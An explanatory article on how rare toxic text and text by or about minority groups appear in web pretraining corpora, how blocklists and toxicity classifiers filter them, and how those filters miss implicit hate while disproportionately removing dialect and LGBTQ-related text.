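# Rare toxic and minority-related text in training data and its effect on language models

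## What the long tail of web text is

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. By adding one word after another, it can write a page or answer a question. Developers train such models on enormous collections of web pages, which contain more or less everything people write in public, from recipes and football reports to insults and threats. Hateful language makes up a small share of this text, as does writing by or about small minority groups, and the two often contain the same words. Researchers disagree about how much this rare material shapes a model, whether removing the hateful part makes models safer, and who is harmed when developers try to remove it.

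### From web page to assistant

Most of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large sample of the public web and gives the copies away. Its August 2026 archive holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

A web corpus, a large collection of web pages used as training text, is usually what remains of this material after a long series of filters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one such series in unusual detail. The team started with 104 Common Crawl archives containing 252.6 billion documents. They first removed the 0.9% whose addresses matched a blocklist of spam and adult sites. Rules about length removed another 40%, rules about symbols 22%, and a rule against repetitive pages about 12.5%. After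 some smaller steps, including one that kept only English, 38.7 billion documents remained. Three-quarters of these were copies or near-copies of other pages, and deleting them left 9.7 billion. The team then scored each page for quality, dropped the lowest 40% within each of 24 topics, and repeated the best pages up to seven times.

Almost all of these steps concern the form of a page, and none scores it for hostility. A hateful forum post of ordinary length, in ordinary English, can pass the rules about length and symbols as easily as a polite one.

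In pretraining, the next step, the model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) in the corpus from those before it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. For Olmo 3, this stage covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three-quarters of them from Common Crawl. Two much shorter stages followed, the first weighted towards mathematics, code and question-answering, and the second towards long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so if it is given the opening lines of a rant, it will quite likely produce more of the rant.

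Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues trained their model on example answers to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on tasks with rewards. Many developers also use post-training to discourage harmful output. Post-training uses far less data than the corpus contains. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, lists about 3.7 million text examples for the imitation stage.

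A developer who wants a less hostile assistant can therefore delete hostile pages before pretraining, reward civil answers in post-training, or filter the assistant's output after release. Only the first method keeps the model from training on the hostile text.

### Zipf's law

Some words are vastly more common than others, and the inequality is fairly regular. Zipf's law, which takes its name from the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf, states that the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i:

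f(i) = C / i

Here C is the frequency of the most common item. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7% of all words, and "of", the second most common word, makes up about 3.5%.

The same arithmetic can describe kinds of text. Suppose that a corpus contains exactly 1,000 kinds and obeys the law. The shares have to add up to 100%, so C equals 1 divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000. That sum is about 7.49, which gives the commonest kind 13.4% of the corpus. The rest follows:

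| Rank of the kind of text | Share of each kind | Share of all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 13.4% down to 1.3% | 39% |
| 11 to 100 | 1.2% down to 0.13% | 30% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0.13% down to 0.013% | 31% |

Each of the 900 rarest of the 1,000 kinds of text accounts for less than one page in 700, but together they make up almost a third of the corpus. A "long tail" consists of many kinds of text like these, which are each rare but add up to a sizeable part of the whole. A kind with a small share can still include many documents. In a pool of 9.7 billion documents, like the one behind Olmo 3, the rarest kind would have about 1.3 million.

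Zipf's law fits many real texts only roughly, especially at the two ends of the ranking, and there is no agreed list of "kinds of text" to rank. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the information in web corpora as approximately Zipfian, with a small fraction of facts appearing very often and most appearing rarely. It places low-resource languages (those with little digital text), non-standard dialects and the customs of less-documented regions in the tail, and notes that the literature has no single definition of the tail. The table therefore illustrates only the general shape of the distribution. Finding out how much of a given corpus is toxic, or concerns a given group, requires counting.

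### Two tails with a shared vocabulary

Toxic text, broadly meaning insulting, threatening or hateful language, is one part of the tail. Each study uses its own definition. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, count hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment as toxic, while some of the older definitions they review cover only attacks on a person or group for a characteristic such as race or religion. They also point out that swearing does not necessarily make text toxic, since people swear in compliments too. Researchers call hostility without swearwords or slurs implicit hate.

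Text by or about minority groups occupies another part: the blog of a Sikh wedding photographer, say, or a forum for deaf parents. Such pages are full of identity mentions, words or names that mark a person or group by gender, origin, religion, sexuality, disability or the like. Most of them have nothing to do with hate. The difficulty is that hate aimed at a group also has to refer to the group somehow. Consider five invented sentences:

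- Hate: "Queers are not welcome in this town."
- News: "Police want to know who painted 'Queers are not welcome' on the café door."
- A reclaimed slur: "Happy birthday to my favourite bunch of queers!"
- Self-description: "I am queer, I teach chemistry and I have lived in this town since 1998."
- Implicit hate: "Their sort would be happier living somewhere else."

"Queer" is called "reclaimed" because it was a term of abuse before many of the people it was aimed at began using it for themselves. The news report repeats the hateful sentence almost word for word. The birthday greeting is affectionate if a friend wrote it but may not be if a stranger did, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone. The remark about "their sort" is plainly hostile but contains no word that anyone would think of banning.

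Toxic text and text about minorities overlap in real data. In a study by Atil and colleagues, trained students labeled 11,498 texts from existing toxicity datasets for toxicity and for the group concerned. They marked as toxic half of the texts about LGBTQ+ people, 55% of those about Muslims, 75% of those about Black people and 33% of those about Native Americans. These shares can't be generalized to the web, because the datasets' makers had looked for toxic material, but they do show that a text's topic is a poor guide to its toxicity. The word "black" was among the 25 words that the students most often marked as part of the offending passage. The students' agreement on toxicity was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

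Toxic vocabulary also has a long tail. The students marked 7,065 toxic passages, 1,334 of them distinct. A few familiar slurs and insults made up a large part of the total, while hundreds of other words appeared only a handful of times.

### How developers sort the text

A blocklist is a list of words whose presence causes a sentence or page to be removed. Developers tend to apply blocklists early because matching strings takes little compute. C4, a well-known filtered dataset drawn from Common Crawl, excludes any page that contains even one listed word. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) used the English and German versions of the same public list for a German-first model, but removed a text only if more than 0.5% of its words were on the list. Under that rule, a 1,000-word article with five listed words is kept, while a ten-word comment with one is removed.

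A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how toxic a text is, after training on examples labelled by people or other models. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the predecessor of Apertus 1.5, describes how the developers trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages, on equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, and then removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. This method removes 5% whether the true share of toxic documents is 1% or 10%. The corpus contained 1,811 languages, and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) adds that the team left the text in low-resource languages as it was, so any toxic text in those languages stayed in.

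The classifier researchers have used most is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it could well drive people out of the conversation. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is meant as a probability, so 0.8 means that about eight in ten readers would perceive the comment as toxic. It does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everybody recognises should in principle score higher than a vicious remark that half of readers miss. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a cut-off. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

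A quality filter keeps pages that resemble a chosen reference. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to prefer text resembling chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations over a sample of ordinary web pages. Gold and colleagues had a large language model grade 1.4 million documents from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a less compute-intensive model to imitate the grades, and kept pages that scored 2 or more. More than half of their corpus scored between 0 and 1. Pages that scored below 2 were often advertisements, activity logs and lists of links, which Gold and colleagues say are not necessarily harmful. A quality filter may remove some toxic text, but it is not designed to find it, and it may also remove a harmless page for being chatty.

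Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, rising to 1,000 if each probability was 1/1,000. Researchers use perplexity to check how well a model has learned a particular sort of text, such as a dialect. Developers can also use it to filter pages, discarding those that a model trained on, for instance, Wikipedia predicts badly.

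### Two opposed worries

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early statement of what is at stake. It criticizes the race towards ever larger language models and raises two conflicting concerns about their training data.

One concern is that models learn hostility from the web. Bender and colleagues argue that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in web corpora than in the general population, because the web over-represents some people and drives others away. The pages used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. On Twitter, people who received death threats sometimes lost their accounts while the senders kept theirs. A model trained on such text will reproduce these attitudes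 and perhaps amplify them, and its output may then be posted online and used to train the next model. Bender and colleagues doubted that deleting taboo words would be enough, since much abuse contains none.

The other worry is that filtering a corpus removes text by and about minority groups. C4's blocklist had about 400 entries, overwhelmingly words related to sex, with a handful of racial slurs and white supremacist terms. One entry was "twink", a word gay men use for one another, and Bender and colleagues concluded that the list must reduce the amount of text from online spaces that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. A model would then see less text in which people reclaim slurs or describe themselves positively. Bender and colleagues preferred to choose deliberately what goes into a corpus and document it, instead of collecting everything and filtering it afterwards.

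In 2021 the evidence for the two worries was uneven. Experiments had already found that models could produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts, but the case against filtering rested on reading the word list and reasoning about its likely effects. For GPT-3, OpenAI had used a quality filter that favoured pages similar to GPT-2's training text, Wikipedia and books. Bender and colleagues wrote that what this filter removed, besides unintelligible pages, was "unmeasured (and thus unknown)".

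## Counting toxic text in web corpora, and why filtering leaves some behind

Web corpora are too large for anyone to read in full, so researchers estimate how much of the text is toxic by running an automatic detector over all the pages, or a sample of them, and counting what it flags. Estimates for English web text range from 0.01% to 16%. Most of that spread comes from differences in the detectors and in what each team chose to count, though the corpora also differ.

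### Early scans of web text

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective API to score two corpora of about 8 million documents each: the web text OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. They counted a document as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. By that measure, 2.1% of OpenWebText and 4.3% of GPT-2's corpus were toxic, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist of offensive and sexually explicit Reddit communities when collecting the latter. The two corpora cover different periods and share only about 29% of their documents, so comparing them doesn't measure the blocklist's effect, but the 4.3% does show that a good deal of toxic text got past it. Gehman and colleagues traced at least 40,000 documents in GPT-2's corpus to links on r/The_Donald, a community that Reddit had placed under restrictions, and 4,000 to r/WhiteRights,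 which it had banned.

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, sampled 1% of the files from Common Crawl's November and December 2020 crawl. They filtered the pages by language and ran three hate-speech detectors on the remaining 5.8 million. A neural network trained on Twitter and Reddit posts flagged 5.24% of the pages, an older statistical classifier flagged 4.02%, and a list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38%.

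The detectors flagged similar totals but different kinds of text. The word list found racial slurs. The statistical classifier also found debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories, while many of the pages flagged by the neural network were pornography describing violence against particular ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano concluded that the field was far from having a general-purpose filter.

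### Pages that promote harm and pages that discuss it

A page about a lynching and a page calling for one share many of the same words. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) therefore used three classes instead of the usual yes-or-no label. A "toxic" page promotes harm, a "topical" page treats a harmful subject neutrally, as a news report or medical article does, and a "safe" page doesn't involve a harmful subject. They took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered dataset made from Common Crawl. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify every page under five headings: hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm.

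| Corpus | Toxic, all headings | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, all headings | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.3% | 10.6% | 3.5% |

"Toxic" covers much more here than it does in Perspective API. Over half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl were sexual, and the largest toxic category in FineWeb was self-inflicted harm, which includes extreme dieting. Hate and violence together accounted for only one page in every 300 to 500.

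That share is no lower in the two filtered corpora than in raw Common Crawl, probably because quality filters remove shopping pages and other low-content pages, which raises the share of everything written in full sentences, hateful or not. This would also explain why topical pages are two to three times as common in C4 and FineWeb as in raw Common Crawl. In FineWeb, about twelve pages discuss hate or violence for every one that promotes it, so a filter that doesn't distinguish between the two will mostly delete journalism and history.

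GPT-4o's labels were imperfect. On 491 pages that two specialists had labelled, it identified 79% of the pages they considered toxic (recall), and they agreed with 87% of its toxic labels (precision). For hate and violence, recall fell to 61% and precision to 73%. The main source of error was pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it.

### Extremist text in a filtered corpus

In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) audited Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens used to train the earlier OLMo models. They drew 200,000 documents at random and used several language models to check whether each one met a definition of extremism. Gemma 4, a mid-sized Google model, flagged 390 documents, and GPT-4o mini confirmed 217 of these in a second check. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read thirty of the confirmed texts closely. Ten were extremist, including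 two that openly called for violence, and six more were hate speech without an extremist narrative. The other fourteen included news reports, rants that were violent or partisan but not extremist, and political posts from countries whose context was unclear.

The models had thus classified roughly half of the 217 documents correctly, which gives about 100 in 200,000, or one in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion non-code documents, so it would hold about 2.5 million such texts. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, 250,000 would remain. The check covered only thirty texts, so the true share of correct verdicts could easily lie anywhere between a third and 70%, but an error of that size would not change the estimate's order of magnitude. Nikolaev and Mattheis call their figure a lower bound because they had no practical way to check the documents that the models had rejected.

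None of the thirty texts was jihadist propaganda. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest this may be because online platforms have long enforced strict rules against jihadist groups in particular. If so, platform moderation has already filtered out some of this material.

Small, carefully selected corpora have the same problem. BabyLM is a competition to train models on at most 100 million words of text meant to resemble what a child encounters. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports racist slurs and sexual insults in that text, and a hand check of 200 flagged sentences confirmed that the vast majority were toxic. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the corpus contained more toxic and hateful sentences than the training text of BERT, a well-known larger model. The organisers have released a detoxified version for this year's entrants.

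### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of how much toxic text a corpus contains can vary widely with the method used. Gehman and colleagues found that 2.1% of OpenWebText was toxic, whereas *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of ten corpora, reports 16.47% using a different classifier. For C4, it reports 5.75% with that classifier but 0.01% with a list of toxic words. The low word-list figure is expected because C4's makers had already deleted every page containing a word on their own blocklist, which makes a second word list a poor way to measure the toxic text that remains.

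The same analysis found toxic language in 10.52% of the documents in S2ORC, a collection of academic papers, which is nearly twice the rate for C4. The difference is more likely due to the length of the papers than to more abusive writing. Suppose that a detector wrongly marks one harmless sentence in 1,000, and that a document counts as toxic if any of its sentences is marked. A harmless document of 100 sentences then has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of being counted as toxic. A detector that averages over the whole page can instead miss one toxic paragraph among twenty harmless ones. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API on web pages, they split each page into pieces of 500 characters and kept the highest score.

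The number of matches required to count a page matters at least as much. In Luccioni and Viviano's sample, 17.78% of pages contained at least one entry from the list of hateful terms, 6.38% contained three or more, and 1.16% contained ten or more. They reported the middle figure because single matches are often innocent. With the same pages and the same list, a cut-off of one match gives a figure about fifteen times as large as a cut-off of ten.

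Definitions of extremism also differ, although in Nikolaev and Mattheis's audit the choice of definition affected the count less than the choice of model. They compared the British government's definition, which concerns ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance aimed at other people's rights or at democracy, with definitions by two scholars, J. M. Berger and Alex Schmid. Berger's covers groups that see hostile action against outsiders as necessary to their own survival or success. Gemma 4 flagged 195 documents using the British definition, 205 using Schmid's and 301 using Berger's. Llama 3.3, a larger and older model from Meta, flagged 1,356 in the same sample using Berger's. The definition did affect the kind of text flagged. Mattheis read ten texts for each definition, and four of those flagged using Berger's were plain hate speech, compared with none of those flagged using the British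 government's.

Percentages from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, because they measure different things. For hate in the narrow sense, the most trustworthy figures come from the two audits that checked their models' output against human judgement. They found about 0.05% in Dolma and 0.2 to 0.3% in the three corpora studied by Mendu and colleagues. Both audits probably missed some hate. The older figures of 4 to 6% probably include a lot of text that is merely crude, sexual or about race.

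### Why filters leave toxic text behind

Filtering leaves some toxic text behind partly because a developer with billions of pages can't use the careful methods that auditors apply to samples. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining corpora, rules out Perspective API because Google limited how much text a user could send it. The paper instead describes a smaller classifier trained to imitate Perspective API's scores. That classifier is likely to miss the same kinds of text as Perspective API, which found only 51% of the toxic pages in Mendu and colleagues' test. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) measured how much time a similar substitution saves. On one Nvidia H100 chip, the language model Llama 3.1 took 205 minutes to grade 100,000 passages, and their small classifier took 5. At those speeds, grading a billion passages on one chip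 would take almost four years with Llama and about five weeks with the classifier.

Quality filters also leave hate speech behind. Luccioni and Viviano divided their sample into thirds by perplexity, counting the lowest as the best. This worked against pornography. Three or more sexual terms appeared on 3.11% of the pages in the worst third and on 0.42% in the best. But it did almost nothing against hate, which is often written fluently. The neural detector flagged 5.66% of the worst third and 5.77% of the best.

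Blocking websites helps only where hate is concentrated. In Dolma, the extremist and hateful texts that Mattheis identified all came from different sites, and most of the openly extremist sites supplied only one page to the sample of 200,000. Other texts were comments on message boards and informational sites that no one would block outright. The one clear exception was Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment, which supplied five documents. That would correspond to about 125,000 in the full corpus.

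Word lists and many classifiers also miss implicit hate. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists and two toxicity classifiers over sentences from Common Crawl. They then gave 257,210 sentences that none of the four had flagged to three "guardrail" models, which developers normally use to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. One guardrail marked 2,948 of them, a little over 1%, as toxic or demeaning to a group. A guardrail's verdict doesn't prove that a sentence is toxic, because readers disagree about where this sort of hostility begins. For example, all three guardrails flagged a sentence accusing the Democrats of using asylum as a guise for bringing in foreigners as voters, but a human annotator wanted to keep it as a political opinion.

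Many detectors were also trained on text unlike web pages. Dolma's toxicity filter was trained on forum comments (*Dolma*, 2024), and most hate-speech research has used short posts. Mendu and colleagues tested HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, and it found 29% of toxic web pages. After they retrained it on labelled web pages, it found 78%. GPT-4o supplied the labels in this test, so the figures measure agreement with GPT-4o. The training examples accounted for most of the improvement. Doubling the amount of text that another model could read at once, from 512 to 1,024 tokens, raised recall only from 79% to 81%.

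Developers have far fewer resources for filtering toxic text in languages other than English. Mendu and colleagues studied only English, and Arnett and colleagues found that lists of offensive words, labelled data and benchmarks were lacking even for major European languages. The Apertus team filtered only its 20 largest languages for quality or toxicity, because web text in smaller ones is already scarce.

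### Old books and new slang

Hateful vocabulary changes over time, so a filter made for one decade can fail on another. Arnett and colleagues found this problem in Common Corpus, a collection of out-of-copyright books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. A classifier built for modern web text gave high toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors garbled other words. In one set of old newspapers, "bitch" occurred often and always meant a female dog or some other animal.

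They therefore had Llama 3.1 grade 2 million passages in nine languages from 0 to 3 on each of five scales: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, ability, and violence. On every scale except violence, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0. In each collection, between 0% and 3% of the texts received the top score. These rates are rough because the researchers had compared candidate models with human judgements on only about fifteen passages.

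They trained their small classifier, Celadon, on these grades, and other teams soon adopted it, though not always carefully. The highest score Celadon can give in any category is 3. *The German Commons* (2025), which documents a corpus of openly licensed German text, notes that no paragraph scored above 3 and concludes that the corpus contains very little toxic material. Its finding that on average 95% of paragraphs scored 0 is more informative.

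New slang creates the reverse problem, because a word list contains only words its compilers knew. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon that tracks hateful words over time, compares about a billion sentences from old newspapers with modern online posts and finds words that have moved from harmless to offensive use. The paper acknowledges that the direction of this change is partly an artefact, because newspapers seldom printed abuse except in quotations. Still, a list has to be kept up to date, and a corpus may contain pages from more than a decade of crawls. A blocklist written at the start of that period would miss words coined later, while one written at the end might delete old pages that used a word innocently.

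### Cut-offs set by quota

A fixed quota, like the 5% per language in *Apertus*, makes the amount of text removed predictable, but it leaves toxic text behind in any language where toxic text exceeds the quota. In a language with 100 million pages, a 5% quota removes 5 million. If only 1 million pages are toxic, the filter removes 4 million harmless ones even if the classifier ranks every page perfectly. If 10 million are toxic, at least 5 million remain.

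The ranking was also far from perfect. The Apertus classifiers were trained mostly on grades that Arnett and colleagues had collected for historical text, and were then applied to modern web text. The Apertus team also counted a passage as toxic if its grades on the five scales added up to more than 0, whereas Arnett and colleagues treated totals of up to 3 as harmless in most cases. In Celadon's training data, 36% of passages scored above 0 for violence and only about 7% for race and origin. Classifiers trained on such labels may well have learned to recognise accounts of violence, such as war reporting, better than hate.

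The Apertus team did not apply its toxicity filter to two English collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, on the grounds that an earlier filter had already selected them for educational value. FineWeb-Edu supplied the general English web text for the first 5 trillion of the model's 15 trillion training tokens, so no toxicity classifier had checked that text.

### How errors add up when toxic pages are rare

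Even a good filter leaves many toxic pages in a large corpus and removes many harmless ones, because harmless pages are so much more common. If 2% of a billion pages are toxic, close to the figure for C4, the corpus contains 20 million toxic pages. A filter that catches 79% of them, the recall Mendu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, removes 15.8 million and leaves 4.2 million. If it also wrongly removes 1% of the 980 million harmless pages, a rate assumed here for illustration, 9.8 million harmless pages are lost.

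The share of removed pages that were really toxic, the filter's precision, is

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of toxic pages, r the share of them that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless pages that it wrongly removes. Here the result is about 62%. The second column below repeats the sum for a filter that looks only for hate and violence, with the lower share and lower recall that Mendu and colleagues found there.

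| | All toxic pages | Hate and violence only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a billion pages | 2% | 0.3% |
| Pages the filter should remove | 20 million | 3 million |
| Share of these it catches | 79% | 61% |
| Left in the corpus | 4.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Other pages wrongly removed (assuming 1%) | 9.8 million | 10 million |
| Precision | 62% | 16% |

The rarer the target, the larger the share of mistakes among the pages removed. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the filter wrongly removes 1% of harmless pages. If it removed only 0.1% of them, its precision in the first case would rise from 62% to 94%. The precision of real filters may be well below 62%, however. Two annotators who reviewed 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged, although the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

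By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o's 87% precision can't be assumed to hold on the web, because at most about a third of the pages in that test were toxic, compared with a few percent in a real corpus. A developer can reduce the 4.2 million by lowering the cut-off, but the filter will then delete more harmless pages, and these deletions affect some groups more than others.

### What samples miss

Most of these figures come from samples. A random sample works well for estimating a share of one or two percent, but it is nearly useless for finding something very rare. If one page in a million contains a particular kind of toxic text, a sample of 200,000 pages will contain 0.2 such pages on average, and about 82% of samples that size will contain none. A corpus of 5 billion pages would contain 5,000. *BeanCounter* (2024), which describes a corpus of business documents, cites a toxic share of 0.2%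 in one large training corpus and similarly warns that random draws could miss the worst passages. A sample can also include just a few pages from a cluster, such as a single forum's archive, so that they look unrelated.

Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, indexed all of their text instead of sampling it. They used the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of the filtered FineWeb-2 data that the Swiss project behind Apertus had prepared for training, about 1.5 terabytes in total. The index records which documents contain each word and where. They then looked up each term in a published lexicon of slurs and insults, which had 53 entries for German, 75 for French and 24 for Italian. On average, a German or French entry appeared as a phrase in about 7,600 documents and an Italian one in about 5,900. The true averages may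 be higher because the search software, Elasticsearch, stops counting at 10,000 documents by default.

A page can contain an insulting phrase without insulting anyone. For "halt die Fresse", roughly "shut your trap", the highest-ranked German results included a mug sold by a rock band, a page of joke sayings, a parody encyclopedia and some machine-generated spam. The ranking favours pages that repeat a phrase, so ordinary abuse, which tends to contain it only once, would appear further down. A search for listed words also misses implicit hate, but it covers every page and is quick to repeat. The German phrase searches took less than a tenth of a second on average, so an auditor who learns of a new slur can check the whole corpus for it the same day.

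## Whose text the filters remove

Filters make more mistakes on text by or about some groups than others. Toxicity classifiers are more likely to flag harmless text when it is about gay or Muslim people or written in African American English, because text of both kinds is often labelled "toxic" in their training data. Blocklists affect some of the same groups because they count a listed word against a page whatever the page is about. Quality filters favour certain topics and styles, and in one test they removed more text about men than about women.

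### Identity words as evidence of toxicity

Abusive commenters name the groups they attack, so a classifier trained on labelled comments learns to treat the names of those groups as evidence of toxicity. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw demonstrated this in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), using comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They traced the problem to imbalances in the training data. In the dataset they released, 57.4% of the 868 comments containing the word "gay" were labelled toxic, according to *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020).

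That makes "gay" a strong signal. Suppose 10% of comments in a dataset are toxic, so the odds of a comment being toxic are 1 to 9. Among comments containing "gay", the odds are 57.4 to 42.6, about 12 times as high. A simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence multiplies the odds by about 12 when a comment contains "gay". Other words can outweigh this in a long, friendly comment, but "Some people are gay" contains no other informative word, so it gets a toxicity score of about 57%. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that real classifiers behaved similarly, predicting "Some people are gay" to be toxic and "Some people are straight" to be harmless.

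Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) note in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the names of other frequently attacked groups, such as Muslims, have the same effect. They also warn that the choice of cut-off can drastically change how biased a classifier appears, and propose measures that do not depend on one. Perspective API had the same bias against identity terms. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) point out in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* that its errors often fall on members of the attacked groups, whose comments are censored for mentioning their own identity.

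Developers can reduce this statistical error by collecting more harmless comments that mention the groups, but collecting and labelling them is expensive. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* instead gives the existing comments different weights, to stop identity words from predicting the label. In the example above, each toxic comment containing "gay" would count as 0.10/0.574, or 0.17 of a comment, and each harmless one as 0.90/0.426, or 2.1 comments. Toxic comments would then make up 10% of the weighted total for that word, as they do in the whole dataset. In tests on three datasets, weighting worked about as well as collecting extra data. However, it can only correct for words that somebody thought of in advance, so it is poorly suited to dialects, which can't be reduced to a list of identity words.

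### Annotators who misread a dialect

Many African Americans and some other people use African American English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets widely used to train hate-speech classifiers. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and compared the estimate with the labels. African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection, of about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger, of about 100,000.

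A classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, against 9.0% of those in the English that the dialect model associates with white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on the tweets in African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is possible because so few of those tweets were labelled inoffensive. The classifier got 5.7% of all the tweets in African American English wrong, so if it got 46.3% of the inoffensive ones wrong, those can have made up at most about 12% of the total. The way the collection was made probably contributed to this imbalance. Its makers started with 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech and searched for tweets that contained them, which finds friendly uses of reclaimed slurs as well as hostile ones.

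Some of the labels were doubtful as well. Sap and colleagues showed paid online workers 1,351 tweets and asked whether each could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when workers were told to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, adding a few words of context reduced the "yes" answers by more than a fifth, and the people who label training data usually see no context.

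The disparity also appears without the dialect estimate. On 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the same classifier was about 1.5 times as likely to mark an African American author's tweet as offensive as a white author's. Calling this bias assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally inoffensive on average, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a systematic racial skew in all five Twitter datasets it tested.

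### What blocklists delete

A blocklist can produce a similar result without using labels. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without its blocklist and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The list's original purpose was to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. In C4, it removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%). Those documents made up 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

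Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. The 16 groups that were largely sexual held only 31% of the documents. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Part of the gap may come from how dialect was measured. The dialect model classifies text by its vocabulary, and the blocklist contains a reclaimed racial slur that Sap and colleagues count among the markers of African American English. A page with that word is therefore more likely both to be classified as African American English and to be removed. But the blocklist does remove African American English by matching words common in it, so the overlap is no reason to dismiss the figures.

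The blocklist explains little of the scarcity of African American English in C4, though. After filtering, 0.07% of the documents were in that dialect, and restoring everything the blocklist deleted would raise the share only to about 0.11%. The rest of the shortage must come from the web itself, the crawl, C4's other filters, or the dialect model, which was trained on tweets and may not recognise the dialect well on web pages.

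Words for sexual orientation were more strongly associated with deletion than words for race or ethnicity. This resembles the loss that Bender and colleagues had predicted from reading the word list, but a developer might reasonably want most of the deleted pages removed. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and only 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. These included discussions of same-sex marriage and dating. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists at all.

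Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared the same blocklist with six other filters. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and identified eight ways of keeping harmful text out of pretraining data. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned none. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers have lost interest in filtering pretraining data for harm and prefer post-training, and that those who do filter now publish less about how they do it.

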